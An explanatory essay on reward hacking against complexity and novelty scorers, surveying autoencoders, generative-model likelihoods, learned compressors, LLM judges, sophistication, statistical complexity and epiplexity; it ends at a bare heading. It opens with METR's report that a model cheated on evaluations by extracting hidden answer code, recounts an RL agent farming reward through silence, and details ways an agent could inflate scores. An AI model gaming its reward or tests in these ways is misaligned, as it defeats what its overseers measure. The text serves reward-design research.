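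AI models already exploit the programs that score them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures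 robust. The tasks involved software rather than complexity rewards, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

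## Can an agent fool a neural network that scores complexity or novelty?

A neural network learns regularities from examples, so a scorer trained on photographs might recognize leaves and rooftops where gzip finds no repeated sequences of bytes. Experiments with such networks show that they often give high scores to the wrong images, and that deliberately searching for errors uncovers much larger errors.

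### The visual-complexity reward

Buckley and colleagues built their scorer from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder compresses an image into 256 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. That is far too few numbers to hold every pixel, so the networks have to rely on regularities in the images. Buckley and colleagues trained the autoencoder for 2,000 rounds of 320 images each.

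1. Cut the image into sub-images of 512 by 512 pixels and run each one through the encoder.
2. Collect the feature maps. Each layer of the encoder has many filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image, and a feature map records how strongly one filter responds at each place.
3. Compute the entropy of every feature map and add up the results over all sub-images, layers and filters. Call the total r.
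4. Rescale the total to (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min), where r_min is the lowest total so far and r_max is the highest total possible in theory.

The researchers meant this to approximate effective complexity, which counts only the description of an object's regularities.

They tested the reward in a simplified version of the strategy game *Tiberian Sun*. In each round, the agent saw an enemy unit and chose a unit to fight it. After a win, a program filled the next square of a map with buildings and units, and after a loss it emptied the most recent one. The researchers compared four rewards, with 250 training sessions for each:

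- a reward only at the end of the game;
- an ideal reward of +1 for each battle won and −1 for each battle lost;
- the visual-complexity score of the map after each battle;
- the number of different pixel values in the same picture, which they call visual entropy.

Agents rewarded for visual complexity learned about as fast as those given the ideal reward. Both rewards worked better than the one given only at the end of the game, and the gap grew with the game's length. The simple count did worse than visual complexity, most clearly in games of 40 battles.

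The researchers then worried that stronger units might also have more intricate pictures, which would give the agent hints about what to choose. So they replaced the battles with Cartpole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and filled squares of the same map for as long as the pole stayed up. This time the simple count beat visual complexity, and even the ideal reward. The researchers suggest that random variation in the count made the agent explore more.

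In both tests, a program filled the map's squares in a fixed order, so any score that rises with the number of filled squares would have tracked the agent's progress. Compressed size would probably have worked too. The agent decided only which unit to send or which way to push the cart. It had no action for laying random tiles, repainting a building or covering the camera, so the experiments could not have revealed gaming. They didn't test preservation either, since the buildings went up on undeveloped terrain and the reward rose as that terrain disappeared.

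An agent that controlled the picture could easily exploit the count of distinct pixel values. On the black and white test plot, one black tile on a blank field gives a count of 2, the same as the forest. In a colour image of a million pixels, a smooth gradient with a different shade at every pixel gets the highest possible count.

### Does the scorer exclude noise?

Buckley and colleagues argue that their scorer cannot give noise a high score. The information in a noisy image does not fit through the 256 numbers, so the decoder cannot rebuild the image, and a measure that accounts for the rebuilding error will exclude noise. But the formula they print only adds up entropies from the encoder and has no term for the rebuilding error.

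Whether noise then scores above a forest depends on the filters. Suppose the entropy of a feature map depends on how often each value occurs in it, and apply two simple filters to the test plot. The first subtracts each tile's left neighbour from the tile. In a field of noise, the result is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. In a forest image where neighbouring tiles match nine times out of ten, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. The second filter counts the black tiles in each three-by-three block. Noise gives 2.63 bits, because most totals are near the middle. The totals for a forest with dark and light patches might be spread more evenly over the ten possible values, giving up to 3.32 bits. A trained encoder has many filters, and the researchers report no score for a noisy image, so their claim remains untested.

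A designer could add the missing term, for example by cutting the score when the rebuilt image differs greatly from the original. This would probably deal with fine-grained noise. But an agent with a copy of the network could feed 256 random numbers into the decoder and lay out the resulting image on the ground. The autoencoder should rebuild most such images well, since they came from its own decoder. The new term could also penalise a real forest if the network had trained only on pictures from a game.

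The rescaling step creates another loophole because r_min is the lowest total so far. Suppose r_max is 100, r_min is 50 and the forest's total is 60. The agent receives (60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.2 for each image of the forest. If it briefly covers the camera and the total drops to 0, r_min also becomes 0, and the agent receives 60/100 = 0.6 for each image of the same forest from then on. A designer can close this loophole by fixing r_min in advance.

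### Simple images look familiar to generative models

Early work on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, showed that neural networks can be unreliable on unusual images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on images that no person can recognise but that classifiers label with high confidence. Nguyen's group evolved these images by keeping those with the highest scores, changing them at random and scoring them again. An agent can use the same method even if it sees only its reward.

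A generative model might seem safer, because it learns to assign a probability to every possible image. A designer could train one on pictures of forests and cities, then reward high-probability images, or reward low-probability ones as novel. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these probabilities separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers.

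The researchers measured the result in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model would need for each colour value in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 3.464 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for house numbers, which it had never seen. With 3,072 colour values per image, that is about 10,600 bits for a photograph and about 7,300 for a house number. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model made the same errors. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

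Serrà and colleagues found that the likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. The table gives averages for PixelCNN++, another model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Bits per colour value |
|---|---|
| A single colour | 0.25 |
| House numbers | 1.19 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.21 |
| Traffic signs | 2.51 |
| Noise | 8.22 |

To check this, they averaged the noise over larger and larger squares, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They also found a correlation of −0.96 between the likelihoods and the sizes of the same images as PNG files, so the network and PNG compression ranked the images in nearly the same way.

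So an agent rewarded for unlikely images would produce noise, and an agent rewarded for likely ones would clear the plot and leave it blank. More training would not fix the noise problem, because each colour value takes 8 bits to store and no model can average fewer than 8 bits per value on uniform noise. This follows from the same inequality that proves noise has the highest entropy.

### Subtracting the compressed size

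Serrà and colleagues corrected for simplicity by subtracting the size of the compressed file:

S = (bits the model needs) − (bits a general-purpose compressor needs).

A high S marks an image as unfamiliar. The single-colour images get a high S because they take few bits under the model but even fewer under the compressor. The next table shows how well S detects unfamiliar images when the model is Glow and the compressor is FLIF, an image format. Each figure is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

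| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | S |
|---|---|---|
| A single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| Similar photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A designer could reverse the sign and reward the number of bits that the trained model saves over the compressor. Noise would earn almost nothing because neither the model nor the compressor can shorten it. A blank field would also earn almost nothing because the compressor already shortens it to very few bits. Pseudorandom tiles would score no better than noise. A forest should score well if the model has trained on forests. Of the learned scorers discussed here, this one comes closest to the intended ranking of the test cases.

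The reward would still have weak points that an agent could find. The score rises when the compressor does badly, so the agent would look for images that the compressor handles worse than the model does. The choice of compressor matters even without an agent. With a model trained on clothing, S detected handwritten digits almost perfectly using FLIF (0.997) but no better than guessing using the JPEG 2000 format (0.493). These tests used fixed collections of images that nobody had designed to score well. The reward would also favour whatever resembles the training pictures, so an unfamiliar habitat could score badly.

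Later work hasn't removed the bias from the likelihoods themselves. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) reduced it for two pairs of image collections by changing the model's starting distribution, but the method was hard to apply to complex data. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports that the bias persists in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and confirms it for rectified flows, a newer, related type.

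### Small changes that inflate a learned compressor's output

Some neural networks are compressors. A learned image compressor turns a picture into a grid of numbers, and a part called the entropy model predicts how probable each number is. The more probable a number is, the shorter its code. A designer might use the length of the resulting file as a complexity score, although it is not an upper bound on K(x), because the restored picture differs slightly from the original.

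In *MALICE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make these files as long as possible by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. They attacked six compressors, each at six quality settings, using 24 photographs. When the attacker has access to a network's weights, the attack has three steps.

1. Calculate whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the estimated file size.
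2. Shift every pixel a little in the direction that increases it.
3. Scale the change back if it exceeds the limit, an average of about 7 brightness levels out of 255, and repeat.

The researchers also tried the attack without access to the weights. They trained a simple substitute network that imitates JPEG, altered the photographs to enlarge the substitute's files, and gave the altered photographs to the real compressors. The table shows how many times larger the files became for four of the compressors, with the range over the six quality settings.

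| Compressor | With the weights | Without the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest entropy model | 1.6 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Entropy model that also uses neighbouring values | 17.1 to 56.3 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| The same, with a deeper encoder | 6.0 to 30.1 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| The same, with attention modules added | 2.8 to 8.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

Random noise of the same strength barely changed the file sizes, so testing a scorer with noise would not have revealed the weakness. More accurate entropy models, which compress ordinary photographs better, were mostly easier to attack. JPEG generally resisted attacks better than the learned compressors when the attacker had no access to the weights.

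If an agent could make a file 56 times larger, the original picture would account for less than 2 per cent of the agent's reward. The agent might do this by putting a faintly patterned film over the lens. This would be harder than changing a digital file, because the pattern would have to work in changing light and despite the camera's noise.

*NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2025) tested newer compressors, including JPEG AI, the first standard for neural image compression. Attacks designed to increase file size still did so considerably. Bigger networks tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.724 between a network's size and how well attacks worked on it. Resistance to one kind of attack did not carry over to others. One family of compressors strongly resisted attacks on the quality of the restored image but was the most vulnerable to attacks on file size.

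Bychkov and colleagues tested two standard attacks that only submit images and observe the output, without seeing inside the network. With 10,000 tries per image, the damage was negligible, which is the most favourable result for designers. But the attacks targeted picture quality, not file size, and an agent that received a score every second would make 10,000 tries in less than three hours.

### Language models as judges of interestingness

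A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting, so it could probably classify a field of static as dull. OMNI, a 2023 method, uses a language model's judgement of interestingness to choose which tasks an agent should practise. The agent is rewarded for completing the tasks, so making a dull task sound interesting would not increase its reward. If the reward were the language model's judgement, the agent would have an incentive to influence that judgement.

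In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent using rewards from a neural network that scored text for sentiment rather than interestingness. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, the scoring network, which was smaller than Mixtral, rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

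The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The judge rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Conversations had a fixed length, so short turns left room for more replies and more reward. Some agents also stopped leaving blank lines between turns to fit in more empty replies.

The researchers had tried to prevent this sort of behaviour by limiting how far the agent could stray from Mixtral's own way of writing the teacher's part. They allowed a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Ten nats are enough to switch to behaviour that Mixtral itself would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and once both sides have gone silent, staying silent adds little to the divergence. The researchers also prove, for an idealised model, that simple behaviour in new situations adds little divergence, almost regardless of how much trusted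 behaviour the model has trained on.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated untrained Mixtral the better teacher in 88.7 per cent of conversation comparisons with the 20-nat agents, and more complex or unpredictable in 96.0 per cent. So a language model could detect the collapse afterwards, but its ratings were not part of the agents' reward, and the agents had never been trained to score well on them.

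### Gibberish from novelty rewards on text

A reward for novelty would lead the agent to write gibberish. Suppose a language model gives a text x the probability β(x) and the agent receives −log β(x), so that less likely texts get higher rewards. Random characters would get a higher reward than anything a person would write, because they are far less likely. This is the same failure as with noisy images. A better language model makes it worse, because it gives ordinary sentences a higher probability while random characters stay unpredictable.

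The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from the language model. If the agent writes x with probability π(x) and the penalty has weight λ, the agent receives

−log β(x) − λ log(π(x)/β(x)).

When λ = 1, the two terms with β cancel, leaving −log π(x). The average of this term is the entropy of the agent's own writing, which is highest when every string of characters is equally likely. The penalty therefore makes the reward independent of the language model, and the agent does best by typing at random.

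For larger λ, the best policy writes each text with a probability proportional to β(x) raised to the power (λ − 1)/λ. If the language model assigns a sentence 100 times the probability of a garbled version, the agent writes the sentence only 10 times as often as the garbled version at λ = 2, and about 66 times as often at λ = 11. There are far more garbled strings than sentences, so even a moderate shift towards each of them can fill the output with gibberish. A very large λ prevents this, but the agent then writes almost exactly like the original model and the novelty reward has hardly any effect.

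### Retraining, ensembles and adversarial training

A designer who notices the agent exploiting the scorer can retrain the network on the agent's images. If the scorer rewards unfamiliar images, as random network distillation does, retraining lowers the reward for the agent's images but also for the forest. If it rewards images that it can predict or rebuild well, retraining would raise the score of the agent's images. The designer therefore needs people to look at the agent's images and label them worthless, one kind of pattern at a time.

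As with compressors, a designer can use several networks and keep the lowest score. Ensembles can help with images that nobody has optimised. In figures that Serrà and colleagues collected, a method based on several generative models distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, while S scored 0.950. The same method scored only 0.766 at distinguishing handwritten digits from clothing, while S scored 0.998.

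Networks with similar training also tend to share weaknesses. All three types of model that Nalisnick and colleagues tested scored the house numbers too high, so taking the lowest score would not have corrected the error. Bychkov and colleagues found that a picture altered to attack one compressor often works on the same compressor at other quality settings, and sometimes on a compressor with a different design. Cohen and colleagues considered ensembles for a related purpose, approximating a cautious version of the model that limits the agent. They were reluctant to endorse ensembles where a failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

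Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data, so the network learns to handle them correctly. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a review, concludes that defences of this kind take more resources to develop but can protect better than defences added to a finished compressor. Added defences may fail against an attacker who adapts to them. Bychkov and colleagues tested nine added defences, such as flipping the picture or cleaning it with another network before compression. For some compressors, the undefended version often did better even on attacked pictures, and some defences made the files larger. They found no publicly available compressor that had been through adversarial training.

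Adversarial training also usually assumes that the attacker makes only small changes, such as a few brightness levels per pixel. The correct score is then clear, because a faintly tinted image of a forest should get the same score as the original. An agent that can fell the trees and cover the ground with tiles is not limited to small changes. To train the scorer against it, the designer would have to supply a correct score for every kind of scene the agent might build.

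## Which measures give noise a low score, and can they be computed?

A forest is neither perfectly regular nor random. A measure of structure should therefore be low for a blank field, low for a field of noise and high only for something between the two. Functions of entropy can meet this requirement, but an agent can then score higher than a forest with a field that is half blank and half random. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried instead to split the description of an object into its regularities and its accidental details, and to count only the regularities.

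### Two-part codes

A two-part code describes an image x by first specifying a model, which is a set S of images that includes x, and then picking x out of S. Specifying S takes K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that lists every member of S and then stops. Picking out x takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of images in S.

Suppose an agent chooses 110,000 of the plot's million tiles at random and colours them black. The table compares three models for the image.

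| Model S | Bits to describe S | Bits to pick out the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images of a million pixels | a few dozen | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| All images with exactly 110,000 black pixels | a few dozen more | about 499,900 | about 500,000 |
| This image alone | about 500,000 | 0 | about 500,000 |

The set of all images doesn't capture the only regularity, the share of black pixels. The set containing only this image gives a short total description, but it makes every accidental detail part of the model. The set of images with 110,000 black pixels gives an equally short total description and captures only that regularity.

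Kolmogorov described this trade-off with a curve, the structure function, which gives the shortest total length possible with a model of at most α bits. According to *Meaningful Information*, the curve starts near the length of x, falls as α grows, and stays level once it reaches K(x). For the image with 110,000 black tiles, it levels off within the first hundred bits or so, so a model of that size can capture everything regular about the image.

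### Sophistication and effective complexity

The value of α at which the curve levels off is the sophistication of x. Koppel defined it in 1988 as the size of "that part of the description which describes the string's structure", in a passage that *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes. In symbols,

soph(x) = the smallest K(S) for which S contains x and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small allowance for two-part codes that are slightly longer than the best description.

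Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a close relative, effective complexity, in 1996. Its models are probability distributions instead of sets. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, gave it an exact definition. A distribution E with entropy H(E) has the total information K(E) + H(E), and it counts as a good explanation of x if it meets two conditions:

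- x is typical of E, which means that E gives x a probability of at least 2^(−(1+δ)H(E)) for a small tolerance δ;
- the total information is at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is another tolerance.

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good explanations. Ay and colleagues show that for most purposes the best distribution can be one that gives every member of some set the same probability, so the two measures give nearly the same value.

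They also prove that noise scores low.

1. Let E give every string of n bits the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. Its entropy is n, so every such string is typical.
2. A program for E needs only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits.
3. The total information is therefore about n + log₂ n. A random string has almost the same K(x), in the version of K that they use, so E is a good explanation of it.
4. The effective complexity can't exceed K(E), so it is at most about log₂ n plus smaller terms.

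For a million pixels, log₂ n is about 20 bits. By the same reasoning, the tricks that worked against functions of entropy fail here. An image that is half white and half random belongs to the set of all images with a white half, which a short program can list, so it scores low. Pseudorandom tiles belong to the set of all outputs of their generator, so they score at most about 4,000 bits, the length assumed earlier for the generator's code.

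The forest may score low too. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a short program that makes random choices almost never produces an output of high sophistication. Let P be such a program and x its output. Describing the set of all outputs about as probable as x takes only P and about log n further bits, so the set is a simple model, and x is almost certainly an ordinary member of it. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) proves a similar result for long typical outputs of stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time.

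If simple physical laws and a lot of chance produced the forest, its sophistication could be as low as that of noise. The program that lists the matching set might have to simulate every possible history of the Earth, but the definition doesn't limit running time. So an agent rewarded for exact sophistication would gain nothing by spreading noise, but felling the trees might not lower its reward.

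Ay and colleagues prove that for every length n, some string has a high effective complexity, close to n, although such strings take astronomically long to compute from a short description. But nobody can identify one with certainty. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, any given system of mathematical proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds it.

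Estimating sophistication is also harder than estimating K(x). A better compressor always gives a tighter bound on K(x), but Aaronson and colleagues note that approximating sophistication means solving two linked problems, finding the best model and finding the best description of x under that model. A slight increase in the allowance c can also reduce the sophistication of some strings from nearly n to a constant. Coarse sophistication avoids the choice of c by taking the smallest value of c + soph(x) over all c, but no program can compute it either.

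### Who decides what counts as a regularity?

*Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (McAllister, 2003) argues that a string has no single effective complexity. If the string records something physical, the value depends on what the investigators care about. Given a record of a forest, a forester might treat the spacing of the trunks as a regularity and the angles of the leaves as accidents, while a botanist studying leaves would do the opposite. If the string has no physical meaning, McAllister says, its effective complexity is close to zero, equal to K(x) or arbitrary, depending on the criterion for picking out the regular part. For an image, using the set of all images as the regular part gives a value close to zero, and using the set that contains only that image gives K(x).

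The definition by Ay and colleagues fixes a criterion but leaves some choices open, including the tolerance Δ. They show that every string becomes simple if Δ is large enough. If the forest's K(x) were 585,000 bits, a Δ of about 415,000 would make the forest as simple as noise. Another choice is which distributions to allow. A physicist might accept only theories in which the fine-structure constant, which governs the strength of electromagnetism, comes out near 1/137. This physicist will tend to find a higher effective complexity in the universe than a colleague who regards that value as an accident.

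Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, accept that the value isn't unique in general, but reply that an appropriately defined context could in principle make it unique, and that we can then also learn something from the measure about the context of the investigation. This is a reasonable answer for a scientist comparing theories. But a designer has to fix the context before the agent starts work, for instance by allowing only models that produce living trees, and so still has to list what matters.

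In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) describe two fundamental problems that make many existing definitions of sophistication unsound. They conclude that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively.

A string's sophistication depends heavily on which models the definition allows, as an example from Aaronson and colleagues shows. Koppel's measure requires the program that lists S to stop. Without that condition, S could be the set of all strings whose complexity is at most K(x). A short program can list them by running all programs in parallel, although it cannot detect when the list is complete. Describing this set takes only about log n bits, so no string would have a sophistication much above log n.

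Later work mostly responds by using a narrower class of models, although the score then depends on that class. A narrow class can also make the score computable.

### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues allowed only one model per image, the set of all images that look the same after smoothing. They then replaced sophistication with the complexity of the smoothed image, which they call apparent complexity. In a blog post, *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, Aaronson credits Sean Carroll and Luca Trevisan with pointing out that the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of a smeared-out state could describe a cup of coffee as it mixes.

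The simulation starts as a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, the program swaps one cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle at each step. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell.

To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed the full grid with gzip. To estimate complexity, they added two steps before compression.

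1. Replace each cell with the average of the square of cells around it.
2. Sort the averages into three shades: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream.
3. Compress the result with gzip and record the file size.

The entropy estimate grew as the coffee and cream mixed. The complexity estimate started low, rose while tendrils of cream spread into the coffee, and fell again as the mixture became uniform. On larger grids, the highest entropy grew in proportion to the number of cells, but the highest complexity grew only in proportion to the grid's side length.

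The non-interacting version also showed a rise and fall, although a proof by the same researchers implies that its complexity should stay low. They traced the error to rounding. Where a smooth gradient crosses the boundary between two shades, tiny random differences push some cells into one shade and some into the other, and gzip has to record this speckle. They then used seven shades instead of three, and if a cell was within one shade of the most common value in its row, they changed it to that value. After this correction, the non-interacting version's curve flattened, while the interacting version's still rose and fell. They still had no proof that the interacting version becomes complex, because the size of a compressed file gives only an upper bound on complexity.

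We can apply the three-shade method to the test plot by averaging over 10,000 separate squares of ten by ten tiles. In a field of noise, a square has 50 black tiles on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so only about nine squares will have fewer than a third or more than two thirds of their tiles black. The smoothed image is therefore almost uniformly grey, and a good code can describe it in about 110 bits. Pseudorandom tiles score the same, and a blank field scores close to zero. The forest's score depends on its clearings and patches of shade at that scale.

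But an agent could exploit the rounding error by making each tile black with a probability of one third. The average of every square then falls close to the boundary between two shades and is about equally likely to be rounded to either one, so the score jumps from about 110 bits to almost 10,000.

The correction for gradients would flatten this speckle, but the agent could then paint each square all white, all black or in a half-and-half checkerboard at random. The correction would not merge these shades because they are too far apart. With three equally likely choices for each of the 10,000 squares, the image would score 10,000 × log₂ 3, or about 15,850 bits, which is the maximum under the three-shade method.

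Aaronson and colleagues defend their choice of smoothing on the physical grounds that particles interact with their neighbours and that observers see large features more easily than small ones. This justifies the method for a cup of coffee, which contains no agent trying to raise the score.

### Statistical complexity

James Crutchfield and Karl Young started from prediction instead of description. Suppose a predictor reads a long sequence one symbol at a time. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The causal states and the transitions between them form a model called an ε-machine (epsilon-machine), and the statistical complexity is the entropy of the states:

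C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over all causal states s.

*Information-related complexity* (2013) describes this as the least information, on average, that a predictor must keep track of to predict the next bit as well as possible. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) explains that C is zero if the process has only one causal state. A blank field has only one because the next tile is always white, and so does a field of coin tosses because past tosses never change the odds. This is true even if the coins are biased, so the sparse random dots that scored well under h(1 − h) score zero under C.

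| Sequence | Causal states and their probabilities | C |
|---|---|---|
| All white | one | 0 |
| Coin tosses, fair or biased | one | 0 |
| Black and white in strict alternation | two, each 1/2 | 1 bit |
| White after every black tile, otherwise a fair coin | two, 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.918 bits |

An agent can still raise C using something very close to noise. Suppose it lays the first row of the test plot at random, then gives every later tile a 51 per cent chance of matching the tile directly above it. A perfect predictor reading row by row has to store the last 1,000 tiles, because each one slightly changes the odds for the tile below it. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of those tiles are equally likely, so C is 1,000 bits. Yet this pattern would save a compressor only about 290 bits out of a million, and a person would see static. If the chance of a match were exactly 50 per cent, C would be zero.

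A practical scorer might miss this pattern, because nobody can tabulate 2¹⁰⁰⁰ causal states. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* mentions a procedure for estimating causal states from sequences of discrete symbols, but *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) reports no general-purpose way to construct the ε-machine. An estimator limited to short histories would treat the echo as noise, but it would also miss long-range structure in a forest.

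Aaronson and colleagues discuss a measure by Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger that extends the idea to patterns that change in both space and time. For each point, it counts how many bits of information the surrounding region's past gives about that region's future. If the tiles change at random, the past gives no information about the future. But Aaronson and colleagues note that a fully mixed cup of coffee will score high if its particles move very slowly, because its past and future contain almost the same random arrangement. An agent could therefore lay random tiles once and leave them. Yesterday's tiles would predict today's perfectly, so the noise would score about one bit per tile.

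### Epiplexity

Epiplexity limits the computing time of the observer. Finzi and colleagues consider programs P that give a probability to every possible dataset and can also generate samples, both within a time limit T. For data X from some random source, they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over the source. This is a two-part code in which the program is the model. The epiplexity, S_T, is the length of P*. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which counts the bits that look random to an observer with that much time.

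Noise has a large H_T and an S_T close to zero, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. Pseudorandom data get the same scores. If a generator outputs n bits and no efficient test has an advantage greater than ε, Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. For a secure generator, nε shrinks towards zero as the seed gets longer.

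With epiplexity, a scorer doesn't need to tell pseudorandom tiles from noise, because both earn almost nothing. Encrypting a library, which raised an agent's reward when the score was compressed size, would now lower it. Finzi and colleagues explain that adding a time limit to Koppel's measure would not have the same effect, because pseudorandom data have short, fast programs and so the measure would not recognise them as random. The time-limited measure would also give every string a trivial score.

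#### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. A network's file size would overstate what it has learned, so they estimate how many bits it absorbed during training. Their simpler method, prequential coding, uses the network's loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode a batch of data. It subtracts the finished network's loss on each batch from the network's loss when that batch was new, then adds up the differences.

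Suppose the losses on four batches are 10, 7, 5 and 4 million bits, and the finished network needs 4 million for each batch. The estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 10 million bits. With noise that is new in every batch, the loss never falls and the estimate is zero. With blank images, the loss falls almost immediately and the estimate is small.

Prequential coding relies on a rule about shared information that doesn't hold under time limits, so the researchers also use requential coding. In requential coding, a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates, and each step adds the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's to the code length. This gives a valid code for the student network with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, though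 the two methods rank datasets similarly.

Either method needs at least one training run per score, and more to find the best settings. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither provides a low-compute signal for each batch that a network could learn from directly. One of the experiments allowed 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which would take about 100 minutes on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ a second, far too slow for an agent that needs a reward every few seconds.

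#### What the experiments found

In the clearest test, Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict what random rows of 64 cells would become after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. They used three automata, including Rule 30.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | complex, with moving shapes that collide | medium | high |

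The three programs are almost the same length, so their outputs for a given starting row would have nearly the same K(x). Their epiplexity differs because a network with limited time can learn the shapes that Rule 54 produces but can find nothing useful in Rule 30.

In another test, the networks learned from records of chess games. Some records listed the moves and then the final position, while others gave the final position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first records had higher epiplexity. The networks trained on them were much better at judging who was winning and equally good at chess puzzles.

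The researchers also compared text, chess records and small photographs. Text had the highest epiplexity. Photographs had the lowest, although they contained the most information overall. More than 99 per cent of that information was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. This is discouraging for a reward based on camera images, because the structure in a forest would make up only a small part of what the camera records.

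#### Manufacturing epiplexity

Rule 54 also gives an agent an easy way to score well. A program of a few lines can cover the plot with Rule 54's patterns, but a network with limited computing time needs a much longer program to predict them. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length.

Hiding part of the input can raise the score further. In one experiment, a network had to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30 on 32 cells, but the researchers removed the first few cells of the starting row from its input. Although this barely changed the program that produced the data, the network now had to work out the missing cells, and the measured epiplexity rose.

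More computing power can also lower epiplexity. When the researchers trained a network that could run Rule 54 step by step, it suddenly became the better model once it had enough computing time. Epiplexity then dropped sharply, probably because the network had found the short rule. The researchers expect such drops to be rare for natural data at realistic levels of computing. But if a designer gave the scorer more computing power, a pattern the agent had maintained for years might score almost nothing.

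Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures the amount of structural information regardless of its content, and does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task. It might give high scores to both a forest and a field of Rule 54 tiles, and it does not inherently favour the forest.

### Results for the five test cases

The entries below assume that noise and pseudorandom tiles are new in every image. They follow from the definitions and experiments above, though nobody has measured a forest in this way. The smoothing column uses three shades and squares of ten by ten tiles.

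| Case | Exact sophistication | Complexity after smoothing | Statistical complexity | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank field | a few dozen bits | close to 0 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Field of noise | a few dozen bits | about 110 bits | 0 | close to 0 |
| Pseudorandom output | at most about 4,000 bits | about 110 bits | 0 for any practical estimator | close to 0 |
| Living forest | possibly as low as noise | depends on its large patches | above 0 | above 0, but a small share of the total |
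| Fabricated pattern | about the length of the program that makes it, or less | up to about 15,850 bits | as high as the maker wants | high for Rule 54 |
| Can a program compute it? | no | yes, approximately | it can estimate it for short histories | it can estimate it with a training run |

Sophistication is the hardest measure to game with manufactured patterns, but no program can compute it, and it may not give the forest a high score. For every measure that a program can estimate, an agent has some way to score higher than the forest does.

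### A random tile repeated with small errors

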